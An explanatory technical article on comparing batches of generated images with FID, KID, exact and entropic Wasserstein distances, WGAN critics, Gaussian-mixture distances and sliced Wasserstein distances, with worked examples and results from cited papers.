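# Comparing batches of generated images with Wasserstein distances and the Kernel Inception Distance, and when the two agree

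## What does it mean for two batches of images to be close?

An image generator is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that turns random numbers into images. Its developers train it on a large collection of images and want its output to be just as realistic and to show the same kinds of subject in roughly the same proportions. To measure how well it does this, researchers generate a large set of images, often 50,000, and compute a distance between that set and a set of real images. A smaller distance means the two sets are more alike.

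Most papers report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) calls it the "de facto arbiter" of image generation and notes that a shift of half a unit reorders the leaderboard. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), introduced in 2018, is a common alternative. FID belongs to the Wasserstein family of distances, which measure the least that points must move, on average, to turn one cloud of points into another. KID belongs to the kernel family. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two points are, and a kernel distance compares the average similarity within each cloud with the average similarity between the clouds. People use both families to compare batches of images, so it matters when the two agree.

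### Scoring one image and scoring a set

Many measures score one image at a time. If a program removes noise from a photograph and we have the clean original, we can compare the two pixel by pixel or with a formula closer to human vision. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are common measures of this kind. Without an original, we can still judge how an image looks by asking people whether it seems real or by training a model to predict what people prefer.

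When a generator draws a face from scratch, there is no correct face to compare it with. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (Gao, Sun and Su, 2026) contrasts this with a classifier, whose answers we can check against the true labels. A generator is good to the extent that the distribution of its output matches the distribution of the real data. The distribution is how often each kind of image turns up, so we have to judge a generator on a set of images rather than on any single image.

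Judging how images look one at a time ignores the variety in a batch, and the judgements are unstable. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) had online workers distinguish generated images from real ones. The results changed drastically once the workers got feedback on their mistakes, because they learned where to look for flaws.

Matching an original and matching a distribution are different goals, and they can conflict. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, imagine a restoration program that ignores its damaged input and returns a random real photograph. Its outputs have the same distribution as real photographs, so the distance between the two distributions is zero, but the error against the originals is large. They also prove that near the limit of what any method can achieve, lowering the average error makes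 the outputs easier to tell from real photographs. Papers on image restoration therefore often report both kinds of score. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), for example, describes average error per image as the standard evaluation and FID or KID as an additional estimate of how natural the outputs look.

Scores for single images and scores for sets can also disagree when there is no original image to compare against. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) varied the number of steps a generator takes to turn noise into a picture. With more steps, the pictures generally scored higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preference. FID also improved when the real images were faces from the CelebA-HQ or FFHQ collections, but it got worse with some other collections. The worse FID isn't necessarily a mistake, because each picture can become more attractive while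 the set as a whole moves further from the real one.

### From two sets of images to one number

The calculation compares a *reference set* of real images with a *generated batch*, the images a researcher draws from one generator. The reference set may be the generator's own training images or images held out from training. Many groups don't handle the real images themselves and instead download summary statistics that an earlier team released. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) does this wherever such files exist. A generated batch, which is unrelated to the small batches of data a network processes during training, usually contains 50,000 images, the same number used when FID was introduced.

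Every image then has to be resized to fit the input of the network that will process it, which is 299 by 299 pixels for Inception-v3, the usual choice. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank real photographs of faces, 1,024 pixels wide, with two different software libraries. The two resulting sets show the same faces, so their distance should be close to zero, but their FID was 4.36. Faces from StyleGAN2, a strong generator of the time, scored 2.98 against real faces when both sets were resized in the same careful way, so by FID the generated faces were closer to the real ones than the two sets of real faces were to each other. The cause was a filter that does not widen as the image shrinks and so leaves jagged artefacts. KID gave the same wrong order, with 0.0043 for the real photographs and 0.0005 for StyleGAN2. Agreement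 between two distances therefore does not prove that either is right, because errors in the earlier steps affect both.

The *feature extractor* is Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The evaluation discards the category and keeps the 2,048 numbers in the network's last pooling layer, which summarize the image and form its *feature vector*. Comparing raw pixels would work badly. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a white dog and a black dog, which differ in nearly every pixel though both are dogs. The choice of network affects the result, so *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) averages Fréchet distances over the features of five networks.

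Each image is now a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and each set of images is a cloud of points. The last step computes the distance between the two clouds as a single number. Dufour and colleagues stress that this number describes the whole set, never a single image in it. Papers also report it differently. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* evaluates each of its final models three times with different random seeds and reports the lowest FID, following earlier work, while *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* reports averages over three seeds for some of its results.

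### The shape of a cloud: moments and mode collapse

The standard way to describe a cloud of points is by its *moments*, which are averages of increasing complexity. The first moment is the mean, the centre of the cloud, which here has 2,048 numbers, one per feature. The second moments make up the covariance, a table of how widely each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For 2,048 features it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Third moments measure skew, which is whether the points trail off further on one side than on the other. Fourth moments grow when much of the spread comes from a few extreme points. There are infinitely many higher moments.

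Comparing means and covariances is enough to detect a failure that inspecting images one at a time would miss. Suppose the reference set contains a hundred dog breeds and the generator produces only flawless golden retrievers. Each image looks right, but the set is a poor match for the reference set because ninety-nine breeds are missing. This failure is called *mode collapse*, where a mode is a region containing many images from the real distribution. The retrievers lie close together in feature space, so their covariance is far too small, but their mean may be close to the reference mean if they happen to lie near the centre of the reference set.

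This failure has long been a problem for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Salimans and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the generator always returns the same output. They attribute it to the discriminator examining each image separately, which means the training signal doesn't push the outputs to differ from each other.

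A generator can also fail in the opposite way, by covering all the variety of the real images but adding many pictures that resemble none of them. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model with one that has too little variety and one that fits well. FID and KID should both be lowest for the well-fitting model. But swapping the real and generated sets changes neither distance, so the score alone does not show whether a model lacks realism or variety.

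Two clouds can also match in mean and covariance and still differ. Take a single feature, measured as a deviation from its average, and three sets of images in which it takes these values:

| Set | Values of the feature | Mean | Variance | Third moment | Fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-peaked | −1 in half the images, +1 in the other half | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lopsided | −0.5 in 80%, +2 in 20% | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
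| Long-tailed | 0 in 75%, −2 in 12.5%, +2 in 12.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

All the sets have the same mean and variance. The third moment distinguishes the lopsided set from the others, and the fourth is needed to distinguish the two-peaked set from the long-tailed one. The moments a distance compares therefore determine which differences can change its value.

### Where the practice came from

The Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016 as a substitute for human judges, was the first automatic score to become widely used. It is computed by running every generated image through the Inception classifier. The score is high when the classifier labels each image confidently, which suggests a recognisable object, and when the labels are spread widely over the whole set, which suggests variety. Salimans and colleagues found that the score correlated well with human judgement,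 and they advised using about 50,000 images because part of the score measures diversity.

The calculation uses no real images, however, so the score can be meaningless. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) computed it for eight generators of bedroom pictures and for real bedroom photographs. Higher scores are better, but the real photographs scored lowest, at 2.36. Even a failed generator with an FID of 293 scored 2.40.

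Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID to fix this omission in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Two distributions are the same if every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both, but FID compares only the mean and covariance, "for practical reasons". It treats each cloud as a Gaussian, the multidimensional bell curve, and computes the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians. As Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces more severely, with blur, noise, black rectangles and other distortions, FID rose steadily, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even moved in the wrong direction. Bińkowski and colleagues later found the Inception Score steadier in their own version of the test, so the contrast may depend on details of the set-up. They proposed KID, which does not assume Gaussians and compares skew as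 well as mean and covariance.

### Three senses in which two distances can agree

To say that FID and KID "agree" can mean three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Two distances agree at zero if they are zero for exactly the same pairs of distributions. FID and KID do not. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) explains that FID is zero whenever the mean and covariance match, and KID is zero whenever all moments up to the third match. In the table above, FID is therefore zero between any two of the three sets, while KID is zero only between the two-peaked and long-tailed sets. A Wasserstein distance computed on the full distributions, rather than on fitted bell curves, is above zero for every pair. A KID of zero thus guarantees an FID of zero, but not the reverse. These results hold for complete distributions; values computed from a finite sample of images scatter around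 or above the true ones.

**Agreement in ranking.** Here the question is whether two distances put several generators in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this: it is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Three of the bedroom generators from Bińkowski and colleagues show both extremes. They are GANs of the same size with different training objectives:

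| Generator | FID (lower is better) | KID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD GAN | 31.95 | 0.028 | 2.80 |
| WGAN-GP | 41.39 | 0.039 | 3.12 |
| Cramér GAN | 54.18 | 0.050 | 3.44 |

FID and KID rank the three generators identically, with a correlation of 1. The Inception Score reverses the order, giving a correlation of −1 with both. But three generators have only six possible orders, so two unrelated scores would match one time in six. Using all eight generators in that comparison is a better test. FID and KID again rank them identically, while the correlation between FID and the Inception Score is about −0.24.

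Two sets of scores can give the same ranking even when their values differ. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) computed FID for eight settings of a generator, once using 25,000 images and once using 50,000. The smaller sample gave higher scores, for example 39.79 instead of 38.97, but the order of the eight settings was the same.

Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of one model from different random seeds and ranked them by FID twice, once without guidance and once with it. Guidance is a setting that pushes each image harder towards the requested category. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.73, and eight of the 25 copies moved by five places or more.

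Two distances **agree in detection** if both show that the same difference is larger than chance would produce. Chance matters because even two sets of real photographs rarely score zero against each other. Chen obtained an FID of 58.6 for 512 real ImageNet pictures against other real ones. The gap between two generators' scores also doesn't come with a margin of error. Gao and colleagues describe a diffusion model that scores 4.67 with 50 sampling steps and 4.16 with 100, and point out that FID alone cannot show whether the improvement is significant.

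A *permutation test* gives a scale for judging the distance between real and generated images. The test pools the two sets, shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" at random, and recomputes the distance. Repeating this several hundred times shows how large a distance arises when the labels mean nothing. If hardly any shuffle gives a distance as large as the actual one, the difference is probably real. In Chen's example, which uses a composite score Chen designed, about a third of the shuffles matched or exceeded the score for held-out real photographs, so the test found no difference. For a set of noise images, none of the 499 shuffles did. Two distances can rank ten generators in the same order and still disagree on whether the best one is detectably different from real photographs.

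## How is the Wasserstein distance between two batches computed?

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. The usual picture is a pile of earth that must fill a hole of the same volume. There are many ways to move the earth, and the work each takes depends on how much earth travels and how far. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942.

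### From transport plans to matchings

Mathematicians call a plan a *coupling*. It is a joint distribution over pairs (x, y) in which x on its own follows the first distribution, P, and y on its own follows the second, Q. It specifies how much of the weight at each x goes to each y. For a chosen power p of at least 1, the Wasserstein-p distance is

W_p(P, Q) = (the minimum, over all couplings, of the average of ‖x − y‖^p)^(1/p)

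where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the two points. With p = 1 this is the average distance travelled. With p = 2 it uses squared distances, and papers often leave out the final square root and report W₂². Squaring makes long journeys expensive: one point that moves two units costs as much as four points that move one unit each.

Two batches of n images make the problem more concrete, because every image has the same weight, 1/n. A coupling may split one image's weight among several targets, but splitting never lowers the cost. Any plan that splits is a weighted average of one-to-one matchings, and its cost is the same weighted average of their costs, so at least one of those matchings is as cheap. The distance is therefore the cost of the best pairing:

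W_p^p = the minimum, over all one-to-one pairings, of (1/n) × the sum of ‖x_i − (partner of x_i)‖^p

A program fills an n-by-n table with the cost of pairing each image in one batch with each image in the other. It then picks one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as small as possible.

### One dimension: sort both batches

If each image had only one feature, sorting both batches by that feature and pairing the points in order would give an optimal matching without a search, in time proportional to n log n. To see why, take two points x₁ < x₂ in one batch and y₁ < y₂ in the other. Pairing x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁ gives a larger total squared distance than pairing them in order, and the difference is 2(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁). With plain distances, the total for the crossed pairing is never smaller. Any matching that contains crossed pairs can therefore be uncrossed without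 increasing the total, until the smallest point is paired with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.

In an example small enough to check by hand, the reference set has two points, −1 and 1. Batch A is this set shifted to the right, and batch B is the same set spread out.

| Batch | Points | Sorted matching | Wasserstein-1 | Squared Wasserstein-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
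| A (shifted) | 0, 2 | −1 → 0 and 1 → 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B (spread out) | −2, 2 | −1 → −2 and 1 → 2 | 1 | 1 |

The crossed matchings are worse. For A the average distance would be 2 and the average squared distance 5, and for B they would be 3 and 9.

Batch A is wrong only in its centre, and batch B only in having twice the correct spread. Each Wasserstein distance is the same for both batches, because every point moves one unit in both cases and the formula ignores direction. The two distances differ when some points move farther than others. For a batch {−1, 3}, one point stays put and the other moves two units, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is still 1 but the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is 2.

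### Many dimensions: slow to compute and slow to converge

Points in a 2,048-dimensional space have no order, so sorting can't pair them. Two batches of ten images can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one, but Bischoff and colleagues explain that its running time grows with the cube of the number of images. Going from 5,000 images to 50,000 multiplies the running time by a thousand, and for 50,000 images, the table of distances between pairs has 2.5 billion entries.

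Sampling error is a worse problem than computing time. Researchers want the distance between two distributions, but they only have samples. In three or more dimensions, the error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of images and d is the dimension. Halving the error therefore takes about 2^d times as many images, which is eight times as many in three dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty.

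The relevant dimension here is the data's *intrinsic* dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary, which can be far lower than the number of pixels or features. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, cite estimates of around 20 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and for the CelebA faces. They drew pairs of batches from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian, so the true distance was zero, but the distance computed with 10,000 points in each batch was still far from zero. Extrapolating from the trend, they estimated that an error of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ points.

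Real photographs behave the same way. The exact Wasserstein-1 distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared pixel by pixel, was 41.21. Both sets come from the same collection, so most of that distance probably comes from the finite sample size rather than any systematic difference between the sets.

A further experiment shows how badly this can mislead. Stanczuk and colleagues measured the average distance from batches of real CelebA faces to three other batches: real faces, copies of the average face, and the centres of clusters of faces, which look like blurred portraits. The distance was 47.91 for the average face and 39.44 for the cluster centres. It was larger for the real faces than for either of these.

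In d dimensions, a random draw from a standard Gaussian lies about √d from the centre, while two independent draws lie about √(2d) apart. Matching can pair each point with a nearby one, but in high dimensions nearly all the possible partners are about equally far away, so matching reduces the distance only a little. In the Gaussian simulations, a batch made of copies of the centre had a smaller distance than a genuine sample once d passed about 15. A generator that always returned one blurred average would therefore score better than a perfect generator.

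### The entropic approximation

A standard way to soften both problems is to give up on the strictly cheapest plan. *Entropic regularisation* adds a second term to the cost:

W_ε(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings, of (average cost + ε × KL)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the plan is from one that splits each point's weight equally among all points in the other batch. The plan stays close to the best matching when ε is small and spreads each point's weight over more partners as ε grows.

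The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version. It starts from a table with an entry exp(−cost/ε) for each pair, which is near 1 when the cost is small relative to ε and near 0 when it is large. It rescales each row to its required total, then each column, and repeats until both sets of totals are right. Each pass takes about n² operations and runs well on graphics processors. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, scaled the method to batches of a million points.

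The blurring introduces a bias. With the two-point reference set, squared distance as the cost, and ε = 4, the best plan for comparing the reference set with itself sends about 27% of the weight to the wrong point, and the regularised cost is 1.52 instead of zero. A generator trained to minimise this cost produces points that shrink towards the middle of the real ones. For very large ε they collapse onto a single point, the mean or the median depending on the cost.

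The *Sinkhorn divergence* corrects for this by subtracting what each set costs against itself:

S_ε(P, Q) = W_ε(P, Q) − ½ W_ε(P, P) − ½ W_ε(Q, Q)

Feydy and colleagues proved that, for every positive ε, this quantity is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, provided that the distributions have bounded extent and the cost is either distance or squared distance.

As ε shrinks to zero, the Sinkhorn divergence becomes the ordinary transport cost. As ε grows without limit, it becomes half the square of a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel distance on which KID is built, with minus the cost as the kernel. We can see why from the formula. Once the plan pairs everything with everything equally, W_ε(P, Q) is simply the average cost between the sets, and the other two terms are average costs within each set. For batch B and squared distance, the average cost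 is 5 between the sets, 2 within the reference set and 8 within the batch, which gives 5 − 1 − 4 = 0. The other cases work the same way:

| Cost of moving a point | Batch | Limit as ε → 0 | Limit as ε → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | A (shifted) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distance | B (spread out) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Squared distance | A (shifted) | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance | B (spread out) | 1 | 0 |

With squared distance as the cost, the limit on the right is the squared gap between the two means, so it is zero for a batch with the right mean but the wrong spread. With plain distance, the limit reflects errors in both the mean and the spread. The cost therefore determines which MMD the limit is, and the two batches with equal Wasserstein distances may or may not have equal MMDs.

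Regularisation reduces the number of images needed, but a larger ε gives a result that is less like a Wasserstein distance. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) proves that the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension, as it does for an MMD, so four times as many images halve it. The constant grows as ε gets smaller, however, so a close approximation to the Wasserstein distance needs enormous samples. The paper also shows that, for small ε, the regularised and true transport costs differ by at most about 2εd log(1/ε). When Stanczuk and colleagues repeated their 20-dimensional simulation with ε = 100, batches of 500 points were enough to bring the divergence close to zero. Two random points in that simulation are only about six units apart, so ε = 100 spreads the transport weight almost evenly over all pairs of points, and the result is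 in effect an MMD.

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, tried the Sinkhorn divergence on Inception features as a score for image generators. They found it better to compute the two correction terms by matching independent halves of each set than by matching each set to itself. This is probably because a sample is at almost zero distance from itself when ε is small, while two independent samples from the same distribution are not, so only the second comparison cancels the sampling error. Using independent halves doubles the number of images needed.

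### The dual form and the critic

The Wasserstein-1 distance can also be defined without matching images. This definition uses functions f that assign a number to each image, where f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than the distance between x and y. For each function, we subtract its average over one batch from its average over the other. The largest difference over all such functions is the Wasserstein-1 distance.

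Under any matching, f(x) − f(y) is at most ‖x − y‖ for every pair, so the difference between the averages can't exceed the average distance between paired points. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that for some f, the difference equals the smallest average distance any matching achieves. In the two-point example, f(x) = x works for batch A, where its average is 1 on the batch and 0 on the reference set. The same function gives 0 for batch B, which has the same mean as the reference set. For batch B, f(x) = |x| works, with an average of 2 on the batch and 1 on the reference set. A badly chosen function gives too low a value, which can be 0 even when the two sets differ.

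Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, used a neural network as f and called it the *critic*. They wanted a new way to train generators because older GAN objectives stop giving guidance when the real and generated distributions do not overlap. For two parallel lines a distance θ apart, the Jensen–Shannon divergence behind the original GAN is log 2 for every θ other than zero, while the Wasserstein-1 distance is θ and falls smoothly as the lines approach. To limit the critic's slope, they clipped each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01, a method they described as "clearly terrible". Clipping keeps the slope below some unknown constant K, so the critic estimates K times the distance.

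The critic's estimate followed image quality. It fell as pictures of bedrooms improved during training and stayed flat when training failed. Arjovsky and colleagues still did not propose it as a way to evaluate generators, because K depends on the critic's design and a finite network may fall well short of the best function.

Others still used a modified version. Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, trained an *independent critic*, used only for scoring, to separate generated images from validation images that the generator had not seen in training. They kept the same architecture and clipping throughout so that K would stay roughly constant. On small CelebA faces, the critic ranked three generators of increasing depth, all trained by maximum likelihood, in the expected order. It also revealed overfitting,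 since generated faces were much closer to the training faces than to test faces. Tang (2020), in *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, used the same idea on artificial 1,024-dimensional data, with 25,600 points on each side, and divided the estimate by the critic's slope.

How close do such estimates come to the true value? Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, checked on pairs of sets small enough to match exactly. For two sets of 512 CIFAR-10 images the exact distance was 24.78. They trained each critic for 500 steps, on batches of 512 or of 64 images, and then evaluated it on the full sets:

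| Method | Estimate, training batches of 512 | Estimate, training batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 4.00 | 2.34 |
| Gradient penalty | 11.10 | 3.59 |
| c-transform | 24.77 | 24.16 |

The gradient penalty is a later replacement for clipping that pushes the critic's slope towards 1 during training. With this penalty, the critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance was at best less than half the true value, and it varied by a factor of three when only the batch size changed.

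Longer training does not seem to make the estimate accurate. Stanczuk and colleagues trained a gradient-penalty critic for 300,000 updates on their two fixed sets of 10,000 images, tried many settings and corrected for the slope, but the estimate was still about ten times too small. Even for points in a plane, drawn from a mixture of eight Gaussians, the true distance was 6.92 times the critic's estimate at the end of training.

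A critic that always underestimated the distance by the same factor would still rank generators correctly, and the result of Danihelka and colleagues suggests that this can happen when every detail of the critic stays fixed. But the ranking may be wrong for generators that fail in different ways, since a network may find the best function for one kind of failure and miss it for another. The estimate is of little use as a published score because values from different laboratories' critics can't be compared.

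### Why not compare the pixels?

The accurate method in the table, the c-transform, drops the slope limit. It uses one function for each batch and computes the second from the first so that the pair always satisfies the constraint. In the experiments of Mallasto and colleagues, generators trained with it produced blurry faces that looked like averages of clusters, while the inaccurate gradient penalty gave the best images, so underestimation is not the only problem. Stanczuk and colleagues saw the same at higher resolution. They then removed the critic and trained a generator on the Sinkhorn divergence of each batch, computed directly, with ε from 0.01 to 100, but the faces were still blurry and alike.

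Part of the explanation is that averages have an advantage in small batches. Stanczuk and colleagues proved that, of all distributions concentrated on k points, the one closest to the data in Wasserstein-1 distance sits on the centres of k clusters. They conjecture that the cost itself is also part of the cause. On raw pixels, ‖x − y‖ adds up differences in brightness, position by position. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel flips every pixel. The shifted copy is then as far from the original as a picture can be, although a person would see no change, while a plain grey square is only half as far away. Stanczuk and colleagues also found ImageNet photographs that were further from a slightly altered copy of themselves than from a photograph of something else. A matching based on these costs can therefore pair a face with a stranger's face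 in similar light before it pairs it with the same face in the shade.

The matching procedure is not at fault, so evaluators keep it but measure the distance between the images' feature vectors, which can be small for a white dog and a black dog. The matching still takes cubic time, and the estimate still converges slowly because feature vectors vary in many directions. Berthet and colleagues say these two obstacles are why FID compares fitted Gaussians instead of matching images. Their own score avoids both by sorting along random directions.

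## How do the Fréchet and sliced distances shorten the calculation?

The Fréchet and sliced distances both avoid computing an exact matching between the original points. The Fréchet distance fits a Gaussian to each cloud of points and uses a formula for the Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians. The sliced distance keeps every point but projects both clouds onto random lines, where sorting the points gives the best matching.

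### The Fréchet distance

Suppose each image had only one feature, with mean m₁ and standard deviation σ₁ in the reference set and m₂ and σ₂ in the generated batch. However we pair the points, the average squared distance between partners is

average of (x − y)² = (m₁ − m₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂

where r is the correlation between the paired values. Pairing the points differently changes only r, so the cheapest pairing is the one with the highest correlation. For two Gaussians, r can reach 1. Sorting pairs a point 1.5 standard deviations above one mean with the point 1.5 standard deviations above the other, and so on along the line, which gives

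W₂² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces this formula to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet, who saw that it holds for any two distributions of the same shape that differ only in centre and width, such as two uniform distributions. (The "Fréchet distance" that geometers use to compare curves comes from his 1906 thesis and plays no part in FID.) The formula also holds for the two-point batches from the previous section, which look nothing like bell curves, because each is a shifted or stretched copy of the reference set {−1, 1}. It gives 1 + 0 = 1 for the shifted batch and 0 + (2 − 1)² = 1 for the spread-out one, the same as exact matching.

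With many features, the standard deviations become covariance matrices. D. C. Dowson and B. V. Landau worked out the formula for this case, and Heusel and colleagues applied it to Inception features to define FID:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean feature vectors, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The power ½ means the matrix square root, which gives the original matrix when multiplied by itself. The result is a squared distance, which papers report without taking its square root.

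The first part of the formula is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds. The second part, the *Bures term*, generalises (σ₁ − σ₂)² to many features. It adds the total variances of the two clouds and subtracts twice the largest total covariance that any pairing of their points can achieve. When the features are uncorrelated within each cloud, so that both covariance matrices are diagonal, the Bures term is the sum of (σ₁ − σ₂)² over the features.

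Suppose two features are uncorrelated in both sets. In the reference set they have means 0 and 0 and variances 4 and 1, and in the generated batch they have means 1 and 0 and variances 1 and 9. The squared distance between the means is 1. The standard deviations are 2 and 1 for the first feature and 1 and 3 for the second, so their squared differences are 1 and 4. The Fréchet distance is the sum of these three terms, 6.

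The Bures term also captures differences in correlation. Suppose both features have variance 1 in both sets and the means are equal, but the features have a correlation of 0.8 in the generated batch and 0 in the reference set. Comparing one feature at a time would show no difference, but the Fréchet distance is 0.42.

The Fréchet distance takes far fewer operations than exact matching. Computing a covariance matrix takes about nd² operations for n images and d features, and the matrix square root takes a multiple of d³. For 50,000 images and 2,048 features, nd² is about 2 × 10¹¹ and d³ is about 10¹⁰. Exact matching with the Hungarian algorithm scales with n³, which is about 10¹⁴. The reference set also reduces to a mean and a covariance matrix, which a team can compute once and share.

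### What the Gaussian leaves out

For features that are not Gaussian, the formula usually underestimates the transport cost. With one feature, no pairing has a correlation above 1, so the true cost is at least (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². It is higher whenever the two distributions have different shapes, because then no pairing reaches a correlation of 1. Matthias Gelbrich proved in 1990 that the Fréchet formula gives a lower bound on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between any two distributions, in any number of dimensions.

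Wu also describes when the bound is exact. The two distributions must have matching elliptical shapes, so that one is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, but they don't have to be Gaussian. For example, the bound is exact for two uniform distributions over ellipsoids.

When the shapes differ, the gap can be the whole distance. For the two-peaked, lopsided and long-tailed sets in the first section, sorting gives the exact squared Wasserstein-2 distances:

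| Pair of sets | Fréchet distance | Exact squared Wasserstein-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-peaked and lopsided | 0 | 1 |
| Two-peaked and long-tailed | 0 | 1 |
| Lopsided and long-tailed | 0 | 0.75 |

Heusel and colleagues justified the Gaussian by its *entropy*, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so choosing it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two moments. This is a good reason to choose a Gaussian if we know only the mean and covariance, but we also have the features themselves and can examine how they are distributed.

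In *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021) tested whether each of the 2,048 Inception features follows a Gaussian across the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Every feature failed the test. This isn't surprising, because the network sets negative values to zero and then averages over the positions in the image, so no feature is ever negative and many values are close to zero.

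With 50,000 images, such a test detects even slight departures from a Gaussian, so failing it doesn't show how large the departure is. *TREND* (2021) gives a better idea of the size by reporting the features' kurtosis, the fourth moment after rescaling to variance 1. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, while the Inception features average 28.6, even when the values cut off at zero are excluded. A few images therefore account for much of the variance of a typical feature.

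FID is still a valid comparison of means and covariances and a lower bound on the transport cost, but the bound is not guaranteed to be close, and someone can exploit the gap. Chen optimised a batch of noise until its FID against real CIFAR-10 images was 0.003, while two sets of real images scored 19.5.

### Several Gaussians instead of one

A *Gaussian mixture* describes a cloud as several overlapping Gaussians, each with its own centre, covariance and share of the points. With enough Gaussians, a mixture can approximate any distribution. There is no formula for the Wasserstein distance between two mixtures, but the *mixture Wasserstein distance* is a practical substitute that allows only transport plans that are themselves Gaussian mixtures.

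Luzi and colleagues used this in an evaluation score called WaM. They take the logarithm of each feature, which flattens the peak near zero, and fit a Gaussian mixture to each set of images. They then make a small table of the Fréchet distances between every Gaussian in one mixture and every Gaussian in the other. An exact transport solver uses the table to move the weights of one mixture onto those of the other, keeping the total of weight moved times distance as small as possible. With a single Gaussian in each mixture and no logarithm, the result is FID.

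They settled on 15 Gaussians for Inception features. Fitting 20 Gaussians took about 100 seconds and computing the distance another 60, compared with about 20 seconds for FID. The larger drawback is the amount of data needed. If 50,000 images are split evenly among 15 Gaussians, each has about 3,300 images from which to estimate a covariance matrix with 2.1 million distinct entries.

The mixture distance is never below the true Wasserstein distance between the two mixtures, because restricting the plans can only raise the minimum transport cost. The Fréchet distance is never above it. *Slicing the Gaussian Mixture Wasserstein Distance* (Piening and Beinert, 2025) gives an upper bound on how much the mixture distance exceeds the true one, which depends on how widely the individual Gaussians spread. The mixture distance is zero when the fitted mixtures are the same, even if the images differ.

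### Sorting along random lines

*Slicing* avoids fitting any distribution. If we project the points onto a line, each image becomes a single number, and sorting solves the transport problem exactly. One line isn't enough, because two different clouds can cast the same shadow on it, so the method averages over many:

1. Draw a random direction u. In practice, this means drawing 2,048 numbers from a standard Gaussian and dividing them by the length of the vector they form.
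2. Project every feature vector x onto the direction by computing u·x, the sum of the products of their entries. Each image now has one number.
3. Sort the numbers for each batch, pair them in order and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat for M directions and average the results.

This gives an estimate of the squared *sliced Wasserstein distance*. For each direction and batch, projecting takes about nd operations and sorting about n log n. With 5,000 images per batch and 1,000 directions, the projections need about 2 × 10¹⁰ multiplications and the sorting only about 10⁸ comparisons. Ten times as many images require a little over ten times as many operations, compared with a thousand times as many for exact matching.

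The error in the sliced distance from using only M directions shrinks like 1/√M whatever the number of features, as Piening and Beinert explain. Under mild conditions, the error from using a limited number of images also shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of features, so slicing avoids the n^(−1/d) rate that makes exact matching need so many images. The sliced distance is zero only when the two distributions are the same, because the projections onto all lines together determine a distribution.

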